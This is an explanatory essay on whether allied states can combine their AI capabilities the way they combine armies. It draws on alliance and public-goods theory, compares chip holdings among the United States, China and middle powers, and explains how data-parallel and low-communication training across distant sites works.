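# Can Allies Combine Their AI Capabilities as They Combine Armies?

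## External balancing and the parts of an AI capability

In the study of international relations, balancing is what a state does to keep a stronger or more dangerous state from dominating it. It can build up its own power by arming or expanding its industry, which scholars call internal balancing, or ally with other states, which they call external balancing. For most of the idea's history, the power in question was military, and allies answered a rival by combining their armies and fleets. Some governments now hope to do something similar with artificial intelligence (AI). The chips, models, data and researchers behind the most advanced systems are spread across several allied countries, largely in the hands of companies, and it is far from obvious that allies can use them jointly, let alone quickly.

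### Why states ally

Scholars usually trace the distinction between internal and external balancing to the American theorist Kenneth Waltz. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz wrote that in a world with more than two great powers, states rely on their own efforts and on whatever alliances they can make for their security. He added that the strength and cohesion of a coalition are hard to estimate. A general staff can count its own divisions, but it has to guess, in part, how many of its allies' divisions will arrive and fight.

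Waltz expected weaker states to ally against the strongest one. Stephen Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, studied the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan and argued that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, which need not be the most powerful. In his account, threat depends on distance, offensive capability and perceived intentions as well as power. In 1950, for example, the United States produced about 40 per cent of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5 per cent. On power alone, the countries in between should have sided with the Soviet Union, but most of the larger ones sided with the United States. Walt (2026) recalled in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* that they did so because the Soviet Union had a large army next door to many of them, whereas the United States was an ocean away and had no designs on their territory.

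The historical record gives some reason to doubt external balancing in general. Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, found that over the past two centuries great powers typically avoided balancing through alliances, and instead consistently armed themselves and imitated their rivals' military advances. But this finding concerns great powers, which were able to balance alone, and a smaller state may not be.

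The capability aggregation model is the simplest account of why allies are useful. It holds that states ally to combine their forces, and that the alliance is about as strong as the total. Turney (2017), in *Putting Power on Paper*, a dissertation on treaties between major and minor powers, called this the dominant approach to the design of alliance treaties but judged it too narrow for partners of very unequal strength. Gannon (2025) found in *Complementarity in alliances* that allies also specialise, so even equally strong partners may contribute different capabilities.

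James Morrow had proposed an alternative in 1991. He defined a state's security as its ability to preserve the arrangements it likes, and its autonomy as its freedom to pursue changes it wants. A weak state has few forces to add to a strong one's, but it can offer military bases or some control over its own policies in exchange for protection. The weak ally gains security and the strong one gains autonomy. Morrow tested the idea on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965, expecting unequal alliances to outlast equal ones. Between equals, any change in one side's strength forces the two to renegotiate who gets what. In an unequal alliance, the weak side contributes autonomy, so changes in its army's strength hardly affect the bargain.

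The terms of Japan's alliance with the United States fit this model well. Under their 1960 treaty, the United States helps defend Japan, and Japan grants it the use of bases. But Miyaoka, in *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*, points out that Japan has also contributed more to security over time, through higher military spending and a wider range of joint operations, without conceding less autonomy in return. The area of the American bases barely changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s. Japan's experience suggests that a junior partner can add a good deal of capability to an alliance without gaining much say in it, though this is only one case, and Miyaoka notes that some scholars of South Korea expect a growing junior ally to reclaim autonomy.

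States can also balance together without a full alliance. Lauro Borges describes the military partnerships between the United States and India and between China and Russia this way. Each side strengthens the other in chosen fields, such as fighter-jet technology and air defences, but neither promises to fight for the other.

### What makes armies comparatively easy to combine

Allies can add their armies together because each state owns and controls its own forces. A government can send a division to an ally's border without negotiating with shareholders, and if the alliance breaks down, it can order the surviving troops home. It can also lend troops to an allied commander for one campaign without giving them up permanently.

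Even so, armies lose effectiveness when they combine. Britain and France fought together on the Western Front for more than three years before agreeing on a single commander for the whole front in the spring of 1918, and British rifles could not fire French cartridges. The share of the members' total resources that remains useful after they combine them can be called pooling efficiency.

The First World War illustrates how much poor pooling can matter. By the figures in Walt's 1988 article, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 per cent of world industrial production, and Germany and Austria had 19.2 per cent, or 69 per cent as much. The three allies would have lost their advantage on paper if distance and divided command had taken away more than 31 per cent of their combined strength. Once Russia had left the war and the United States had joined it, the allied share was 51.7 per cent, and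 the coalition could have lost six-tenths of its strength and still matched Germany and Austria. This calculation is rough, since industrial output is a crude proxy for fighting power and Germany and Austria had frictions of their own. But a coalition can clearly tolerate poor pooling if it has a large surplus, though not if it starts behind.

### The five parts of an AI capability

An AI capability has five parts. Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips on which developers train and run models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. Data is the material from which a model learns. Researchers supply the know-how, much of which firms keep as trade secrets. The fifth part is the right to direct the other four by deciding what to build, who may use it and when to stop.

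Training is the computation that produces a model from data, and inference is running the trained model to do work. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo that argues for a joint project, explains that several countries can share the cost of training because it stays the same however many people use the model, whereas the cost of inference grows with the number of users in each country. The memo projects that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from roughly $0.5 billion in 2025. That projection extends past growth and may be low, because the chief executive of Anthropic, an American developer, expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

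The table puts to each part the questions that an army answers so easily.

| | Who holds it | Can a government send it to an ally? | Can the holder take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | The state | Yes, by order | Yes, less its losses |
| Compute | Mostly companies; some public computing centres | Public machines yes; otherwise it must pay, persuade or legislate | Yes, by ending the ally's use of the chips |
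| Weights | The developer | Only if it owns them or can compel the developer | Remote access yes; a copy no |
| Data | Companies, public bodies, private persons | Often only within privacy and property law | A copy no, nor what a model has already learned from it |
| Researchers | Nobody; they work under contract | No | Only if they choose to return |
| Right to direct | Owners and managers, within the law | Only as far as its own authority reaches | Depends on the agreement |

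Compute is the part of an AI capability most like a regiment, because a country can lend chips to an ally for a month and then take them back. It need not move the chips, since the ally can use them over a network. A country that gives an ally a copy of a model's weights still has the whole model, whereas a country that gives away a tank no longer has it, but the country can never be sure of getting the copy back. The aggregation rule, which determines what the group gets from its members' contributions, also need not be a simple sum. A joint project may depend on its best contribution or be limited by its weakest.

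Allies cannot add together their rights to direct an AI capability. Two governments that each want the final say have no more authority together than separately, and they may not have that authority in the first place. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes a dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a supply chain risk while Anthropic's model Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. If the US government has this much trouble with a firm in its own country, an alliance of governments is presumably in a weaker position.

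### Two coalitions

Two groups of states have reason to combine these parts, and their membership overlaps. The United States leads the first, against China, mainly through Pax Silica, an initiative the State Department launched in December 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes its aim as "a coalition of trusted partners" to compete with China on AI supply chains. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to a timeline by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on wider access to AI.

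The second coalition consists of middle powers, states with substantial resources but far less AI capacity than the United States or China. Abecassis and colleagues call them "bridge powers". The coalition has no comparable charter, but Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney (2026), is a prominent advocate. In *Davos 2026*, a speech at the World Economic Forum, he said that great powers can for now act alone but middle powers cannot. On AI, he wanted like-minded democracies to avoid being forced to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (giant cloud companies). He argued that sharing the cost of autonomy is cheaper than each country building its own fortress.

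Power alone explains neither group. According to Segal's figures, in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent. Japan and South Korea still signed with the stronger side, much as Western Europe did around 1950, whereas balancing against the strongest state would have moved them towards Beijing. Walt's emphasis on threat explains their choice better. It also explains the middle powers' change of mood. In his 2026 article, Walt argues that American tariffs and claims on Greenland and Canada have given old friends a reason to fear Washington, and that they are reducing their dependence on it. He concedes that they have been slow to do so. Reducing dependence is costly, and forming a counterweight raises the usual collective action problem, in which each state would prefer the others to pay.

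The number of chips shows how different the two tasks are. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the United States had AI chips with the same total performance as 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips. China had the equivalent of 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 combined.

If those six handed over every chip, the American total would rise by 7 per cent. The United States therefore has little need of its allies' running compute. Judging by Pax Silica, it wants them for their place in the supply chain. An ally that gets American AI and in return fits its industrial policy to American aims is making something close to Morrow's trade. Bean writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the group's purpose is to sustain American leadership in critical technologies. This coalition could succeed without giving every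 member a say in the models, because success would mean that its best models stay ahead of China's and that China cannot cut off the inputs behind them.

The middle powers compare less favourably. Their combined 79,000 is about a third of China's total and a fourteenth of the American total, before any loss in combining. The potential pool is larger, because this count leaves out South Korea, India and the Gulf states, and the European Union plans five sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but the American and Chinese totals are growing too.

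Their standard of success is also different. Abecassis and colleagues write that a partnership should give its members guaranteed access to competitive models that they govern themselves, and more weight in negotiations over AI. It need not dominate the frontier, the best general capability of the time. Segal is more doubtful. He expects that the middle powers will never catch up if model development goes on demanding colossal amounts of energy, compute and capital, and AI systems begin to speed up their own improvement. Much of the disagreement is about how far behind the best a model can be and still protect the country that relies on it.

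### Pooling, access, coordination and dependence

Pooling means putting separately held resources to a common use that the holders decide on together. Germany and France would be pooling if they trained one model on their public supercomputers, Jupiter and Alice Recoque, under a board that both governments appointed. Much of what governments call AI cooperation is not pooling in this sense.

A health ministry that pays to use an American company's model has access to it but no say in what the company builds next. The members of Pax Silica practise coordination, aligning their policies while each keeps its own resources. The arrangement does not bind them, which is one of the criticisms Bean reports.

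Access becomes dependence when the user can no longer do without it. Suppose a tax office rebuilds its procedures around a foreign model and keeps no substitute. A private firm in that position can look for another supplier, as Abecassis and colleagues observe, but citizens cannot opt out of their tax office. The supplier may then raise its price, degrade the service or end it, a power that the June 2026 cut-off showed.

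In their memo, Abecassis and colleagues compare four routes to advanced AI for a middle power: importing closed models, adopting open-weight ones (whose weights anyone can download), backing a national champion, and joining a multinational partnership. Only the partnership involves pooling, and they rate it best on competitiveness and sovereignty. On cost, they rate it better than a national champion but no better than the other two routes. They advocate such a partnership, and none has yet produced a frontier model against which to test their ratings. The case against open-weight models is also less settled than the ranking implies. They put the lag behind the closed frontier at more than six months in one place and at only three months, for certain capabilities, in another, and they grant that open-weight models may be adequate for many commercial purposes. Their stronger argument is that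 as open models approach capabilities that endanger national security, the states where their developers are based will press for the weights to be kept private.

Pooling also reduces each member's autonomy, because sharing decisions means that its partners may sometimes decide against it. Members may still depend on outsiders for the hardware, and the memo acknowledges in a footnote that sufficient computing power means, in practice, chips produced by American companies.

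## When contributions add up: sums, best efforts and weakest members

A coalition that wants its own AI must first get its members to contribute. Economists have studied this problem in military alliances since the 1960s. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked why NATO's smaller members spent a lower share of their income on defence than the United States did, even though the European members were much closer to the front line and less able to defend themselves alone.

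### Why allies pay too little

Their explanation starts from the idea of a public good. A good is public if nobody can keep non-payers from enjoying it, or if one person's use leaves no less for others. Deterrence within an alliance has both properties. Once NATO has secured Germany and France, defending Belgium costs almost nothing extra, and the others can hardly leave it undefended. Each ally pays the full cost of any forces it adds but gets only part of the benefit, so it adds too few.

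Olson and Zeckhauser imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, and some made-up numbers illustrate their argument. Suppose that when the pair has Q units of defence, one more is worth 10/Q to Big Atlantis and 5/Q to Little Atlantis, and costs 1 whichever of them buys it. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 10 units, the point at which another is worth no more than it costs, and Little Atlantis would buy 5. In the alliance, Big Atlantis still buys 10, and Little Atlantis buys none because it already has more defence than it would have paid for. But one more unit is worth 15/Q to the two together, so they would do best with 15. The alliance has two-thirds of the defence it should have, and Big Atlantis pays for all of it. The burden is less lopsided if a country becomes less willing to pay as it spends more, but Big Atlantis still pays more than its size would justify.

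The NATO figures for 1964 broadly fit. Of the fourteen members Olson and Zeckhauser compared, the United States had by far the largest economy and spent 9.0 per cent of its gross national product on defence, while Luxembourg had the smallest and spent 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation between economic size and the share spent on defence was a moderate 0.49, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Portugal, the second-smallest economy, was an exception. It spent 7.7 per cent, more than Britain, but it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Forces that a country raises for its own purposes can still add to the alliance's total. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that some private fears and quarrels among allies may be good for an alliance.

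For NATO's common pipelines and supply depots, the members instead negotiated percentages, and each paid its percentage of every addition. By Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960, the United States had about 63 per cent of the members' combined national income and 74 per cent of their military spending, but it paid only 37 per cent of these infrastructure costs. Smaller members tended to contribute larger shares of their income to infrastructure (the correlation between size and share was −0.54). The comparison with military spending is imperfect because the smaller members had other reasons to pay for these facilities, which were all in continental Europe, earned foreign currency for their hosts and eventually became the hosts' property.

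Still, the logic of fixed percentages is sound. If Big Atlantis pays two-thirds of the cost of each unit and Little Atlantis pays one-third, both want 15 units, because each one's share of the cost equals its share of the benefit. Members of a joint AI project could likewise agree to pay fixed percentages of the cost of each additional chip.

Olson and Zeckhauser also allow that allies may share burdens more evenly in all-out war, when a country wants all the defence it can get and does not cut its own forces as an ally adds more. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilised. A coalition that believed it was in a desperate race for AI might behave the same way.

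Later tests have supported the theory for some periods and not for others. According to a review of this research in *NATO’s Approach to Multi-Domain Operations* (2023), the correlation lost its significance in the late 1960s. Many subsequent studies found no disproportionate burden, though several found free riding again in the years since 2014. A study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, summarised in Poliscidata's *Free-Riding in Alliances?*, found little evidence that small members free ride. Free riding was not the usual pattern before the First World War either. In *The Triple Entente and the Triple Alliance 1880–1914*, Conybeare and Sandler (1990) found that, with several exceptions, countries treated an ally's military effort as a complement to their own rather than a substitute. Allies seem always to have an incentive to free ride, but one that private benefits or a good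 contract can outweigh.

### Sums, best shots and weakest links

Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that allies' forces add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared this with two other rules for combining contributions. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with a city under attack. If the city has one wall and its strength depends on the builders' total work, their efforts add up. If the attackers can come over the lowest stretch of the wall, only the smallest effort matters, which is the weakest-link rule. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, the best-shot rule applies.

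The temptation to free ride depends on how contributions combine. In Varian's simplest model of a sum, the member with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the work and the others free ride. That member may end up building even if another could do it more cheaply. The outcome is the same under best shot, where a second contributor would waste its money.

Under the weakest-link rule, no member can leave the work to others, because a member that does nothing leaves the whole group with nothing, but no member has a reason to do more than the least willing one. Suppose that both Atlantises value an extra unit of defence at 10/Q. If their contributions were added together, they would buy 10 units between them, although 20 would be best for the pair. Under weakest link, each would willingly provide 10, which is also best for the pair, since raising the minimum by one unit costs each of them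 1. Equal partners can therefore do well under this rule, but unequal partners cannot. If Little Atlantis values defence only half as much, it stops at 5, although 7.5 would be best for the two together.

Even two equal members can get stuck at a low level of effort, because if each expects the other to do little, it makes sense to do little too. Varian finds that this problem is solved when one member commits first and the other can see it. They then settle at the highest level that the less willing member will accept. When contributions are summed, moving in turn can make things worse, because the first member can commit to giving nothing.

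*Hirshleifer's Social Composition Function in Defense Economics* (Sandler, 2006) shows that the choice of rule can greatly change the policy conclusions on burden sharing, counter-terrorism and weapons proliferation. It is harder to tell which rule a real alliance follows. In principle, military budgets could show which rule applies, because a member should respond to the largest effort among its allies under best shot and to the smallest under weakest link. Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler (1994), in *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances*, devised a way to test the two models against each other and applied it to the Triple Alliance and the Triple Entente (1880–1914), the Warsaw Pact (1963–1987) and NATO (1961–1987).

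An alliance may also change its rule. According to *The role of aggregation technologies in the provision of supranational public goods*, NATO followed best shot from 1955 to 1970 and a sum afterwards. The timing makes sense because NATO at first relied mainly on the American nuclear arsenal, which protected everyone, and gave conventional forces a larger part from the late 1960s. By this dating, Olson and Zeckhauser's famous correlation comes from NATO's best-shot years, although their model adds contributions up.

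However, technology does not always determine how allies' contributions combine. Economists expected the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, to push NATO back towards best shot, because a single American shield would have protected the whole alliance. *NATO's Approach to Multi-Domain Operations* cites a 2014 study that looked for this shift and did not find it.

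### How much a pool can afford to lose

Suppose three allies have 50, 30 and 20 units of some resource, and a rival has 80. If the allies' contributions add up, they have 100 units and are ahead. They are behind if only the largest contribution counts (best shot), which gives them 50, or if only the smallest counts (weakest link), which gives them 20.

In practice, even contributions that add up lose some strength when combined. The pool's useful strength is e × S, where e is the pooling efficiency and S is the sum of the members' holdings. M denotes the largest member's holding and R the rival's.

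- The pool beats its best member working alone if e is greater than M/S, here 50/100, or 0.5.
- It matches the rival if e is at least R/S, here 80/100, or 0.8.

At an efficiency between 0.5 and 0.8, the allies are stronger together than any of them would be alone, but still weaker than the rival.

The first ratio depends on how evenly the members share the resource. Three equal allies gain from pooling at any efficiency above a third, but a coalition in which one member holds nearly all of the resource needs almost perfect pooling. In the chip counts of Abecassis and colleagues, the United States had 93 per cent of the G7's total, so M/S was 0.93. If combining all these chips for one task wasted more than 7 per cent of the total, the United States would do better to use only its own. For the other six G7 members, R/S against China is 2.9. Efficiency cannot exceed 1, so they could not match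 China with those chips however well they combined them.

A small new member can also weaken the pool if it complicates the network or the decisions. If a fourth ally brings 5 units, the sum rises to 105, but a pool that had an efficiency of 0.80 ends up weaker than before if its efficiency falls below 0.76.

Softer rules lie between the extremes. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call weaker-link and better-shot goods prevalent, with examples that include building dikes and monitoring the atmosphere. Under a weaker-link rule, the smallest contribution counts most, but the others count too. *NATO’s Approach to Multi-Domain Operations* uses a formula that covers the whole range. It raises each contribution to some power, averages the results, and then undoes the power. A power of 1 gives the plain average, which is the sum divided by the number of members. Very large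 positive powers give a result close to the maximum, and very large negative powers give one close to the minimum. With a power of −1, the three allies get about 29. Adding ten units to the weakest ally's contribution would raise this to about 35, while adding ten to the strongest ally's would raise it only to 30.

### When too little is worth nothing

Some joint goods are worth nothing until contributions reach a set total, just as a half-built bridge carries no traffic. UN DESA (2023), the United Nations' economic and social department, lists this threshold rule alongside the others in slides on global public goods.

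Suppose the same three allies need 60 useful units for a project that none of them can do alone. The pooling efficiency determines whether any of them can stay out and let the others do it. The table uses the same efficiency for two members as for three.

| Pooling efficiency | Useful total if all three join | Members the project cannot do without |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | The 50-unit member, and either one of the others |
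| 0.8 | 80 | The 50-unit and 30-unit members |
| 0.7 | 70 | All three |
| 0.5 | 50 | None; the project fails even if everyone joins |

At full efficiency, the two smaller members can each hope that the other will step in. At an efficiency of 0.7, nobody can free ride, because the project fails if anyone stays out. Losses in combining can therefore make the members more reliable contributors, until the losses are so large that the project becomes impossible.

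But a member the project cannot succeed without can hold out for better terms. It may also hold back out of caution. The 50-unit ally would waste its whole contribution if the others failed to deliver, so it has good reason to wait until they commit, and they have the same reason to wait for it. A coalition can fail this way even when every member wants the project and is able to contribute its share.

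### Which rule fits which part of an AI capability

*NATO’s Approach to Multi-Domain Operations* gives each kind of warfare its own rule for combining allies' contributions. Land, sea and air forces can be treated as a sum because their size matters. Computer networks are closer to a weakest link because a failure at one point can bring down the rest. Space is closer to a best shot because satellites are expensive, but a country that has them can easily share the data they collect. The following attempt to apply these rules to the parts of AI is an inference from how each part works, not an established finding, and some of it is debatable.

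In a training run, allies' contributions add up imperfectly, and the total has to reach a threshold. The run needs a certain amount of computation, which chips in several places can share, but they lose time because they have to keep exchanging results. A smaller pool could reach the same total by running for longer, so the size of pool needed depends on the deadline. If a model takes 240 unit-months of computation, where a unit-month is one unit running for a month, and will be out of date unless it is ready in four months, its developers need 60 useful units at once. The ally with 50 units would take almost five months on its own, which is too long.

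A run with half the computation still produces a model, only a weaker one. But the members can already download open-weight models for free. A joint model that performs worse than these adds little to what the members can do, unless they distrust the open-weight models or need something those models lack. The best open-weight model they are willing to use therefore sets a rough threshold, which rises each time a developer publishes a better one.

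Finished models are close to a "best shot" good. An ally that can use the best model gains little from also having the third best, and three mediocre models do not add up to a good one. "Better shot" is perhaps more accurate, because a second model may be better at some tasks and is a reserve if the first one fails or its owner withdraws it.

Allies' combined inference capacity is close to the sum of their contributions. Most users' requests do not depend on one another, so two equal data centres, one in Japan and one in Canada, can serve about twice as many people as one, provided that both can run the model. Some capacity is wasted when a site's chips are too old or too few for a large model. Deterrence can protect several allies at once, but a chip working for a Japanese ministry cannot work for a Canadian ministry at the same moment. Members of a shared pool are therefore likely to use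 too much as well as contribute too little.

Secrecy depends on the weakest member. A thief has to steal a model's weights only once and will presumably try the worst-guarded copy, so excellent security in one country cannot make up for poor security in another. In Varian's model, weakest-link systems become less reliable as members join, if the members differ in how burdensome they find the effort. The member who finds it most burdensome sets the level for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include a very reluctant one. A coalition may therefore want to stay small to protect its secrets, even though more members would bring more chips.

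Data and researchers fit these rules less neatly. Data roughly adds up, except where members hold the same data. A good idea from one research team is a best shot if the other teams hear about it, but building a large system takes many people's combined work.

### When the owner can shut others out

If a finished model were as hard to withhold from allies as deterrence is, the best-shot rule would predict extreme free riding. The richest or most worried ally would build the model, and the rest would use it without paying. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that military allies faced a similar problem because they could not credibly exclude each other. A treaty commits the large member to defending the small ones before the members agree how to divide the cost. Even without a treaty, abandoning a neighbour to a common enemy strengthens that enemy.

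A model's owner is in a better position, since it can close an ally's account. An ally that wants to use the model then has to offer money or changes in its own policy. Morrow described this kind of bargain between strong and weak states. Exclusion can also correct underprovision. If Big Atlantis can charge Little Atlantis what each extra unit is worth to Little Atlantis, it takes the whole 15/Q into account and builds 15 units instead of 10. Little Atlantis gets a better product than it would have by free riding, but it pays the product's full value to it and depends on its ally's goodwill for the next year's supply. In NATO the largest member complained about the division of costs, but in a coalition built around one member's model, the smaller members may have more reason to complain.

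Users can also share an excludable good through a club, whose members pay for what they use. UN DESA gives the satellite organisation INTELSAT and the Suez Canal as examples. A fee for each use suits inference well because it raises money for more chips and discourages members from crowding each other out. It suits model weights less well. Copying an existing model costs almost nothing, so turning away an ally that cannot afford the fee is wasteful unless the exclusion protects a secret.

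The power to exclude helps a coalition keep its model weights secret. It can withhold the weights from a member with poor security and let that member use the model over a network, so that a thief who broke into the member's machines would not find a copy there. Military allies have no such option with a badly defended stretch of border.

The owner of an AI model cannot withhold some of its benefits from allies. If a better model helps the United States deter China, Japan is safer whether or not it has an account, and the owner cannot charge Japan for that safety. A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer stop others from using the model. A threat to cut off an ally is also more believable in a dispute over prices than in a war against a common enemy, when the owner would suffer from the ally's defeat.

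The power to exclude is less useful to middle powers. They could reserve a joint model for the states that helped build it, so that no state would be tempted to let others reach the threshold and then use the model for free. But this would not persuade the first state to commit, because a state loses nothing by being left out of a project that never succeeds. A state will also contribute little to avoid exclusion if it can download a model nearly as good, or rent a better one from an American company.

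## Training one model on computers in several countries

To train a model together, allies need enough chips between them, and those chips have to work on the same weights without waiting on each other most of the time. Counting the chips is easier than getting them to work together, but the usual figures are less reliable than they seem.

### How many chips the allies have

Abecassis and colleagues took their October 2025 figures from Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, a dataset of more than 500 large installations. It is the basis for the estimate that the other six G7 members have about 7 per cent of the American total and a third of China's. But the dataset, which Epoch AI has since retired, covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance in March 2025. Its compilers relied on news articles, press releases and research papers, and published the Chinese entries only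 in rounded form. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's real stock at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, about twelve times the sum of the three older figures. Epoch AI now uses customs records to track where the chips go, because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 per cent of new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising and reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but relies more on weaker ones.

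Applying these shares to the world total gives only a rough idea of what each side holds, because the shares describe where new chips went and not what each country has running today.

| | Older count (October 2025) | Share of new compute since 2022 | Rough holding, out of 17.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 | 72% | 12.3 million |
| China | 231,000 | about 10% | 1.7 million |
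| Other countries | 79,000 (G7 members only) | about 18% | 3.1 million |

The Chinese figure is at least plausible. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That is roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a stock of about 2 million H100 equivalents.

The table does not show how much computing power the other six G7 members have. If they still have about 7 per cent as much as the United States, as in the older count, they have some 900,000 H100 equivalents. They would still add about 7 per cent to an American pool, but they would have about half as much computing power as China, up from a third in the older count.

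By this count, the countries outside the United States and China together have more AI compute than China, but no coalition includes them all. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many serve customers elsewhere through the cloud. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

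The allies are unlikely to close the gap soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5 per cent of the world's compute in 2031 and China about 15 per cent. The EU's planned gigafactories would add at least 500,000 chips if they open on time. But Broadcom, which supplies Google with its TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that those were equivalent to 2 million H100s.

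Governments own only a small part of the stock. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, who compiled the older dataset, found that companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, leaving about a fifth for governments and universities. Germany's Jupiter has about 24,000 AI chips, while Anthropic's data centre in New Carlisle, in the United States, had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Jupiter and France's Alice Recoque, planned for 2026, belong to the European programme EuroHPC, which also runs several smaller machines. These are research computers, and their operators award time on them to scientific projects. A coalition that wanted a whole machine for several months would have to displace other users.

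### Why distant chips have to keep exchanging results

Training adjusts a model's weights a little at a time. The simplest way to divide the work between sites is data parallelism, in which every site has a copy of the whole model.

1. Each site takes a different part of the next batch of data.
2. It runs the model on that part, measures the errors, and works out how each weight should change to reduce them. The result is a list of numbers, one per weight, known as the gradient.
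3. The sites send one another their gradients and average them.
4. Every site applies the average to its copy, so all the copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

The sites cannot simply postpone the third step, because each gradient is correct only for the weights from which they computed it. They also cannot keep enlarging the batches to reduce the number of updates, because beyond a certain size, extra data hardly makes the gradient more accurate. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 needed about 235,000 updates.

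Within a site, chips exchange data even more often, because a large model does not fit on one chip. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes the chips as updating each other several times a second. That data can stay inside the building, and only the averaged gradients have to cross borders.

When sites train a model with a trillion weights (also called parameters) together, the gradient they exchange is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, at two bytes per weight. Sending it over a link that carries 100 gigabits (100 billion bits) per second takes 160 seconds. If each step takes 10 seconds to compute and the sites exchange gradients after every step, the chips are busy only 6 per cent of the time. If the sites exchanged results once every 500 steps, the chips would work for 5,000 seconds before each wait and be busy 97 per cent of the time.

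In general, if a step takes t seconds, an exchange takes c seconds, and there are H steps between exchanges, the chips are busy for Ht / (Ht + c) of the time. The table applies this formula to three link speeds.

| Steps between exchanges | 10 gigabits per second | 100 gigabits per second | 1,000 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 6% | 38% |
| 10 | 6% | 38% | 86% |
| 100 | 38% | 86% | 98% |
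| 500 | 76% | 97% | 99.7% |

Exchanging results a tenth as often reduces the time spent on exchanges as much as having ten times the bandwidth. Adding sites need not slow each exchange. If the sites form a ring and pass along partial sums, each link carries roughly one model's worth of data in each direction, regardless of the number of sites.

Distance itself causes very little delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so 10,000 kilometres of cable adds a twentieth of a second.

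A rich enough developer could therefore solve the problem by buying bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a plan for a training run about a hundred times the size of the one behind Grok 4, the largest model of its time. The run would use 10 gigawatts of power at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of new fibre. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and the sites would need to exchange data about every five seconds. To complete each exchange in a quarter of a second, neighbouring sites would need a link of 6 million gigabits per second. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres, and that the exchanges would delay training by no more than five days in a hundred.

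The plan is a calculation, not an experiment, but it revises earlier expectations. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that data movement would begin to limit training at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, and the newer plan is for 5 × 10²⁸. The earlier paper suggested that much larger batches might overcome the limit, and the newer plan assumes batches about seventeen times the size of DeepSeek v3's.

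Allies on different continents could not copy this plan cheaply. Its price is based on fibre buried along highways, but Canada, Japan and Germany would have to exchange results through submarine cables. MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, can carry 200,000 gigabits per second. Even if a coalition had the whole cable to itself, each exchange for the 72-trillion-parameter model would take about six seconds, slightly longer than the training step before it. Dedicated fibre looks more realistic for neighbours, such as France and Germany, or for models of today's size.

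### Exchanging results less often

Sites with ordinary connections need a training method that tolerates long gaps between exchanges. The best known, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), works in rounds. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023.

1. All sites begin with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, as if it were the only one.
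3. It then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. With M sites, the average difference is Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ_start − θ_m), where θ_m is the set of weights that site m has reached.
4. A second optimiser treats this average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the starting weights. The sites copy the result and begin another round.

Suppose one weight starts at 2.0 and training at two sites moves it to 1.6 and 1.8. Plain averaging would set it to 1.7. DiLoCo's second optimiser also uses the changes from earlier rounds, so it can lower the weight further if those rounds lowered it too. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that using this second optimiser gives much better models than plain averaging.

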